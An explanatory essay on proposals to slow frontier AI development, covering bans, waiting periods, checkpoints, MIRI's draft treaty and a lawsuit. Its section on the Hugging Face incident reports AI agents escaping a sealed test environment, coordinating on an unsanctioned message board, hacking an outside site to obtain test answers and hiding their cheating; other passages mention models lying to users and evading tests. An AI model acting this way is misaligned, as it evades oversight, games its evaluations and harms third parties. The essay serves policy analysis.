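# Coalitions and time-limited rules as ways to slow advanced AI development

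## What pauses, waiting periods and bans are, and how the debate reached this point

Proposals to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) range from a permanent ban on the most capable systems to a wait of two or three months between models. Researchers, AI company staff, executives, politicians and campaigners have made such proposals since 2023, for different reasons. Some want a ban with no end date, including Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who unveiled a bill to impose one in September 2026. Others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, want development to continue more slowly, with waiting periods and safety checks. President Donald Trump has dismissed calls for a pause. He told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in",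 according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

People on all sides use the same few words to mean different things, which makes the disagreements hard to follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls "stopping or pausing AI development" "infeasible and undesirable". Yet in the same essay he asks Congress to let the government halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. These positions are consistent only if "pausing" means stopping the whole field and "halting" means stopping a particular model that has become too powerful to contain. He seems to intend this distinction, but readers have to infer it.

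### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are often called frontier labs. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It has no single legal definition, and small changes in wording can change which systems a ban covers. In an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording that Common Dreams quoted on 23 September instead covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also forbid AI capable of disempowering humanity.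 An AI without that capability that was exactly as good as a person at most things would be banned under the first version but not the second.

Sanders and Casar treat superintelligence as a threshold that nobody may cross. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, treat it as a matter of degree. They would limit how far AI may exceed people and let that limit change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Trump has made the term more confusing by directing his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents. The title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from that autumn, therefore does not establish that the accord concerns superintelligence in the technical sense.

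Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that each generation might build the next one faster than people could. Researchers worry most about this process combined with misalignment, the risk that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended in ways that show up only later. Whether the process has already begun depends on how much human work the definition allows. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. Casar uses the term for models that build better versions of themselves with no human input.

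A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development, from a short delay to a full stop. A *pause* is a halt to a defined activity that those imposing it intend to lift later. A *moratorium* is a pause imposed by law. A *waiting period* is a set number of days before a developer may use a new model for a given purpose. Amodei, for example, wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to help build the next. A *checkpoint* is a capability level that a developer may pass only after showing evidence of specified safety properties.

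Waiting periods and checkpoints often appear in the same proposal. A developer can proceed once a waiting period ends, whether or not its safety work has made any progress. At a checkpoint, a developer can't proceed without good safety evidence, but one that already has it may lose no time.

### Four forms of rule

Lawmakers can give any of these restrictions one of four forms, which differ in when the rule starts and when it stops.

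| Form | When it applies | If lawmakers later do nothing | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | From enactment, with no end date | It stays in force | Proposed US ban on superintelligence |
| Fixed-term | From enactment until a date set in a "sunset clause" | It lapses on that date | Proposed 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China |
| Conditional | From enactment until a stated condition holds | It stays in force until the condition holds | Proposed halt to new US data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law |
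| Triggered | From the moment a stated event occurs | It has no effect until the event, then starts without a new vote | OpenAI's pledge to pause at its "critical" risk level (a company promise, not a law) |

The column on inaction matters most, because a divided legislature can easily fail to pass anything. Suppose Congress adopts a moratorium on some kind of AI development and then deadlocks. If the moratorium has an 18-month sunset clause, the companies need only wait, while supporters have to assemble a new majority to renew it. If the moratorium runs until Congress passes a safety law, deadlock keeps it in place, and the companies have to get that law passed to end it. The side that needs a new law starts at a disadvantage, because a US statute requires a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

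Politicians nevertheless use "temporary" for conditional rules as readily as for fixed-term ones. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run AI models, "until legislation is enacted" that protects the public from AI. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) calls the same measure a "temporary prohibition", although it has no end date. Under the text in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* (Washington Examiner), the new legislation must be a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", so even a sweeping AI safety act would leave the halt in place unless it contained a clause ending it.

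A conditional rule is formally close to a permanent ban, because Congress can end either one only by passing a law. But with a conditional rule, supporters state in advance what they would accept in exchange for lifting it. That may matter a good deal in a negotiation, though it may not matter at all if the two sides are deadlocked.

Other conditions leave the decision to someone outside the legislature. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the pause as temporary. The agency, rather than Congress, would meet the condition for ending it. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by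 delaying the rules, while one that disliked the pause could end it within months by writing minimal rules. A condition such as proof of safety would require developers to act first, though someone would still have to judge the proof.

Triggered rules raise a similar problem when they take effect, because somebody has to declare that the triggering event has happened. In its safety policy, OpenAI pledges to pause development at the "critical" level until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that in July 2026 several outside safety experts believed OpenAI's systems might have crossed that level. At the end of the month, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. Amodei's proposed power to halt a model that has grown too powerful to contain would also go unused until needed, but public officials would decide when to use it.

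How long a rule lasts is also separate from how long a delay it causes. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is how long each new model would wait, but the statute imposing the wait could be permanent. The 18-month chip ban, by contrast, would expire on a known date but would be absolute while it lasted.

### From the pause letter to the summer of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Six months was a minimum, so they were not asking for a fixed-term rule in the sense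 above.

Development continued, and in 2025 some in Washington attempted pre-emption, a federal law that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, without offering any federal AI rules in return. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's recollection of fighting the attempt.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and in February Amodei said something similar about slowing down. Sanders's data centre bill followed on 25 March, and Ocasio-Cortez's House version on 24 June. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that Trump also signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. That summer his administration also held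 back particular models, with few published rules for doing so. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 changed the politics. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software, in what was supposed to be a sealed environment. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents running on two of its models, one newly released and one a more capable research prototype, had got out onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. By OpenAI's first account, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing, Hugging Face had detected and contained it on its own and reported it to law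 enforcement.

About 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* takes these figures from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, conducted the investigation and published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

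OpenAI had asked for the review and set its limits. The investigators were to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the incident spanned about two months. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI for information about the rest. The investigators also had only a few days in OpenAI's offices, and the AI tools they used to analyse the records were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, as METR's chief scientist put it in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

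The political response was quick. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. In September ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office cited the OpenAI breach and smaller incidents at Anthropic and Meta to justify the superintelligence ban. The breach gave people who feared a loss of control a documented case at a leading developer, but it can't explain the whole shift, since the data centre bill and the lab heads' conditional offers were already months old.

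### The autumn of 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He had changed his mind because of the incident and early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman and Musk agreed within days that development needed to slow, though ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to slowing down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models the same month.

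Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had so far done little to restrain the industry. Sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterms then made some kind of safety legislation more likely. A METR report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research led many forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner, although thezvi, in *AI #194*, thought some of them had overreacted.

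On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which outlined federal legislation, and said that Anthropic would delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks. Altman and Brockman's essay on limits to superintelligence appeared hours later. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is who decides, since Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's leaders describe standards shared by the labs, with no specific role for governments. Neither company proposed to stop. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

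## The case for a prohibition with no end date

Supporters of an open-ended prohibition describe the danger much as Amodei does but disagree with him about the remedy. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compares merely slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff, when the driver should brake.

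A prohibition with no end date can be permanent or conditional. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, want a halt that lasts until the danger has passed, which they think could take decades.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. At first he had only a summary, but he and Casar published the full text when they introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026) links to the text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Their press release lists no other sponsors. The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's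 Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Under the Act, an AI counts as superintelligent if it either exceeds human performance in most domains or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. The ban could therefore cover an AI that was unremarkable at most things if it was good enough at, say, engineering pandemics.

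The ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would prohibit anyone in the United States from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligent AI. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any such system built anyway. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

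The separate pause covers "advanced AI", which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Stan writes that the pause would begin immediately, and that once the department had its staff and rules in place, companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could also order a company to modify or disable a dangerous system, or disconnect it from the internet.

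The bill thus combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a conditional pause. If Congress passed only the ban, companies could approach superintelligence before any official had the staff or authority to judge how close they were. The department might one day license superintelligence if Congress passed the pause without the ban. Congress could also prolong the pause by withholding the department's funding.

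Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

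The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence everywhere, with export controls and coordination among allies as further tools. The new department would work on this with the State Department.

Sanders and Casar justify the bill largely by citing the companies' own statements. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold them to their word. OpenAI did pause some training later that September, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

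Some people inside the industry support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". According to the Los Angeles Times, he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker position than endorsing a permanent one.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

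In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team work out what a worldwide halt would require. They published the draft in November, shortly after a public statement on superintelligence that also made lifting a prohibition depend on safety and public support. They believe developers are not on course to learn how to align superintelligence before building it. But they think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, so a reader can accept their conclusion without sharing their pessimism.

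The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. The coalition would limit computing for new training in three bands:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The agreement's upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A developer could train a model with that many operations during the American pause but not under the agreement. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

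To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. AI developers train frontier models on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Coalition members would find existing chips through supply-chain records, intelligence work, power consumption and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to much more than the giant data centres. Inspectors would at first need physical access to check whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones.

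The coalition would also prohibit some research, a step the authors call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it necessary because better algorithms, as well as more computing, can make AI more capable. On the trend they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over two years, so a limit on computing alone would become steadily less effective. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough for inspectors to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

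Members would first use export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions against countries that refused to join or openly broke the agreement. They could then act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The draft compares this with past interventions against violators of arms-control agreements.

They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that a private company with an aligned superintelligence would concentrate far more power among far fewer people. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

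### Why supporters distrust fixed dates

The argument against a fixed end date starts from the fact that nobody can reliably predict at what scale of training a model will acquire a dangerous capability. Developers may discover the capability only after they have built the model. Governments would then have to control who runs the model as well as limit training, which takes more invasive monitoring. If the model can do AI research, its owners can use it to find algorithms that need fewer chips, which undermines limits on hardware too. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should halt early and not wait for a clear warning. The same uncertainty means they can't show that 10²⁴ operations is the right threshold. They choose a low one because they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

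The paper argues that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not allow enough time for the safety work, since experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Governments would also want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They can end a long halt early if the problems turn out to be easy. If they plan for only five years and need longer, they have to negotiate an extension while companies and rival states prepare to resume.

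A shorter halt might suffice if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, as some at Anthropic hope. The draft accepts that this might work but argues against counting on it. Early systems may not be good enough at the research. More capable systems would be better at it, but building them is the risk the halt is supposed to avoid. People would also have to trust these systems' results before knowing how to align them.

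A fixed end date also favours those who want to resume. They need only wait, while supporters of the halt must win a second vote, possibly after several quiet years in which the rule has prevented the incidents that would have helped their case. Companies may also resume from a stronger position. If the halt covered only large training runs, and algorithms kept improving at the rate in MIRI's draft, then after five years a developer could reach the same capability with about 1/240 of the computing power. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since researchers need large training runs to test some of their ideas. But if research continued during the halt, several years of progress could still take effect at once when it ended.

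These points make a good case that an open-ended halt, once in force, is safer than a five-year halt, but they do not show that supporters should hold out for the open-ended one. A legislature that would accept a five-year halt might reject one with no end date, leaving supporters with neither.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

Other campaigners are seeking a freeze through the courts, which does not require a majority in Congress. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Common Dreams describes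 the aim as a freeze until guardrails are in place, so these plaintiffs are also asking for a halt with no set end date.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop an unlawful practice. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, including computer systems. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits also claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That claim matters because private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.

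Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites incidents in which AI agents hacked companies and government systems, and executives' own warnings about catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* adds that the nonprofits expect the risk to grow as companies hand more of their research to AI. The past hacks may well persuade a judge more than predictions of extinction, because they have already happened. But a judge could respond to them with a narrower remedy, such as an order to make testing secure, and the plaintiffs would have to explain why only a freeze would be enough.

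As of mid-November, no court had issued an order in the lawsuit. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the suit does not seek to shut down existing products. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

State governments have asked for less, since OpenAI could in principle meet their demands and continue development. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion is also pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

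When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill in September, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them but declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his group asked a court to freeze five companies' new models. The group may have considered a freeze that a judge could lift more measured than a permanent ban.

### Existing systems and foreign developers

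Critics can object that the Act might outlaw AI that people already use. On the day Sanders announced the Act, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. The early summary by Sanders and Casar also covered systems that only matched people, so Astra, as Brockman described it, might already have been illegal under that version. The later wording removes part of the problem, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how to compare people with machines in each one.

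The precursor characteristics are harder to defend. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face incident. A ban on every system able to deceive humans would therefore cover products already on sale. Stan's account is milder and says the sponsors' summary lists the ability to self-modify as a warning sign to watch for. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. To ensure that, Congress would need to write precise tests into the law or trust the new department to write them. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may prefer banning a few harmless products to missing a dangerous one, but the companies' customers are unlikely to agree.

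The other main objection is that a ban in one country may only move the work elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI's researchers largely share the worry, and estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even if the United States and China both halted, another developer might reach the same level in only a couple of years unless the halt was enforced worldwide. These figures are for the time needed to reach the existing American frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

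Export controls on chips could lengthen the delay, and the Act provides for them. But its pause would start immediately, whether or not any other country had agreed to stop. The Act can direct American officials to seek a treaty but can't make China sign one, and by the MIRI researchers' reasoning, a halt works only if it covers every country. The case for the Act therefore depends heavily on whether a treaty would follow. The researchers judged in their draft that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept one.

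## The case for waiting periods and checkpoints

Amodei, in two essays, and Altman and Brockman, in a shorter one, argue for slowing AI development without stopping it. They want developers to keep building more capable systems, at a pace that depends on how well people can control them.

### Why slow down without stopping

In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could be able to lead a swarm that took over the entire internet, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The Hugging Face incident had done little tangible damage, but he thought more capable agents behaving the same way might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. He believed the danger would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and the companies spent that time on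 alignment.

According to NDTV Profit, Amodei envisions companies fixing everyday weaknesses in how they monitor models, seal off test environments and manage data. They would also do more research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They would build better tests, because powerful models may evade the present ones. Researchers would have plenty to study in current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

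But researchers could study current models during a full stop too, since even MIRI's draft leaves them in use. Amodei therefore needs separate reasons for rejecting a stop, and he gives three in the November essay. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that the world would lose great benefits. The second reason is personal for him, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

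As thezvi points out, the worry about authoritarian states seems to count only against a pause that China does not join. Amodei doesn't say whether he would support a pause that bound everybody. The lost benefits are a reason to oppose even a universal pause, although his own slowdown would delay them too. His case against a pause therefore depends mostly on his belief that safe development is possible. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Amodei gives MIRI's researchers, who doubt that safe development is possible, no reason to change their minds.

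Amodei also thinks Anthropic does more good inside the race than it would outside. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits pick Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. A law that slowed every American lab at once would ease that tension.

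### Five principles for a law

Amodei wants federal legislation to contain at least five elements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, gives a detailed summary:

1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could share sensitive material with regulators or evaluators alone.
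2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like that of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
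4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and block models that were too capable to proceed without meeting them. Amodei suggests the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

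The testing and pacing rules would both let the government block a model, but on different grounds. Under the testing rules, officials would need to find an unacceptable risk. The pacing rules would let them block a very capable model whose developer had not met the requirements, even if nobody could point to an imminent danger. This considerable power partly addresses the worry that developers may discover a dangerous capability only after they have built the model.

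Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power like the one in MIRI's draft. In September he thought limits on the computers used for training would be easier to circumvent than tests of a model's behaviour. He said the same of limits on using AI to improve AI, but his November plan includes such a limit, the waiting period. Embedded evaluators might make the waiting period harder to evade, because they would be on site during the research.

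thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that the first three principles have teeth. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. thezvi accuses Anthropic itself of writing one safety framework for California's SB 53, a law requiring large AI developers to be open about safety, and keeping another that it treats as the real one. Evaluators have also had less than the full access of employees, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

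Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas. Even if a developer obeyed the federal law, someone harmed by its failure to take reasonable care could still sue.

The November principles build on proposals in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework from that month would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The financial test would exempt small developers, however much computing they used. The computing threshold is the same as in the Sanders and Casar pause. Hot Air quotes a critic who says that Anthropic circulated sample legislation with this threshold, although frontier models now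 take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many.

### What the waiting period would forbid

Amodei suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could increase substantially. He would probably allow narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped to build its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks today's AI can't yet build a successor without human involvement but may soon be able to. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let that happen.

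The waiting period would restrict only the use of a model to build more capable ones. A developer whose model had passed its tests could sell it from the first day of the wait. Its engineers could also keep working on the next model, using any older models whose waiting periods had ended.

Congress would have to decide how much better a model must be before the wait applies. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. A company that improved its models in similarly small steps might argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last, even if the steps added up to a large advance. Congress could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed a wait.

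The exception for safety work could cause more trouble. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research, and the developer would have a strong incentive to call it a safety method. But if Congress removed the exception, researchers would lose their best tool for alignment research during the months the wait is supposed to give them.

### How much it would slow progress

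To illustrate the effect of a waiting period, suppose that building a model takes *d* days and that work on it can't begin until *W* days after its predecessor is finished. Each generation then takes *d* + *W* days, so at most 365/(*d* + *W*) generations are possible in a year.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
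| 20 | 18 | 11 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Close to 0 | No ceiling | 26 | 6 | 4 |

If a model takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait cuts the maximum number of generations a year from 3.0 to 1.7. If AI did most of the work and the build time fell to 20 days, the same wait would cut the maximum from 18 to 3.3. Even if a model could build its successor almost instantly, the wait would limit development to about four generations a year. The wait therefore has its largest effect when AI has automated most of the research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

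All this assumes that developers do not build the next model during the wait, but they would have good reason to do so. While a new model waited, they could use an older one to start building its successor. Even if the older model was less helpful and the work took 30 days instead of 20, a developer could still finish about 12 generations a year, far more than the 3.3 in the table.

Even then, the wait would limit the feedback loop, because no model could help to build another until 90 days after its own completion. If model A helps to build B, and B helps to build C, the chain can grow by only about four links a year, however many other models the company finishes in the meantime. The rule would do more to prevent runaway self-improvement than to slow progress in general. But it would not limit the size of each step, and four very large improvements in a year might be more dangerous than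 a dozen small ones.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waits are too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table partly supports him. A developer that takes 120 days to build each generation and doesn't wait can produce 3.0 generations a year. If AI cut the building time to 20 days, the developer could produce 3.3 a year with a 90-day wait and 4.6 with a 60-day wait. An agency would have to extend the wait to 100 days to hold the pace at 3.0.

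AI already seems to be shortening the time it takes to develop new models. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei is right that even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, but this achieves much less than holding progress to its present speed. To do that, an agency would have to use its powers to lengthen the wait and block models. Yoon's criticism is weaker if we can expect the agency to use them.

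The waits might also fall short of Amodei's own goal. Four 90-day waits would add up to about a year if they didn't overlap with building. If models were only two generations away from critical capabilities, two waits would gain six months, half the shorter delay he hoped for in September.

### Checkpoints and OpenAI's limits

With a checkpoint, the length of the delay depends on the safety work. For example, a rule might apply to any model that can carry out a long hacking operation without human help. Before going further, the developer would have to show that its monitoring catches 99 of every 100 attempts by the model to leave its test environment. If the monitoring caught only half, the developer would have to improve it first, which might take a week or several years. Under a 90-day waiting period, the developer could proceed on day 91 even if the monitoring still caught only half.

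Checkpoints are attractive when nobody knows how hard the safety problems will be. But a regulator needs one way to measure capability and another to tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

Altman and Brockman offer a partial answer to the measurement problem. They propose that labs agree on capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has decided to publish its own figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

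OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged problems with the measure. Figures from different labs are hard to compare, and perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at difficult tasks while staying below the threshold. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

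At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would require developers mainly to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. They chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They also want to limit how far AI may exceed people, even if developers can prove it is aligned, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond their understanding.

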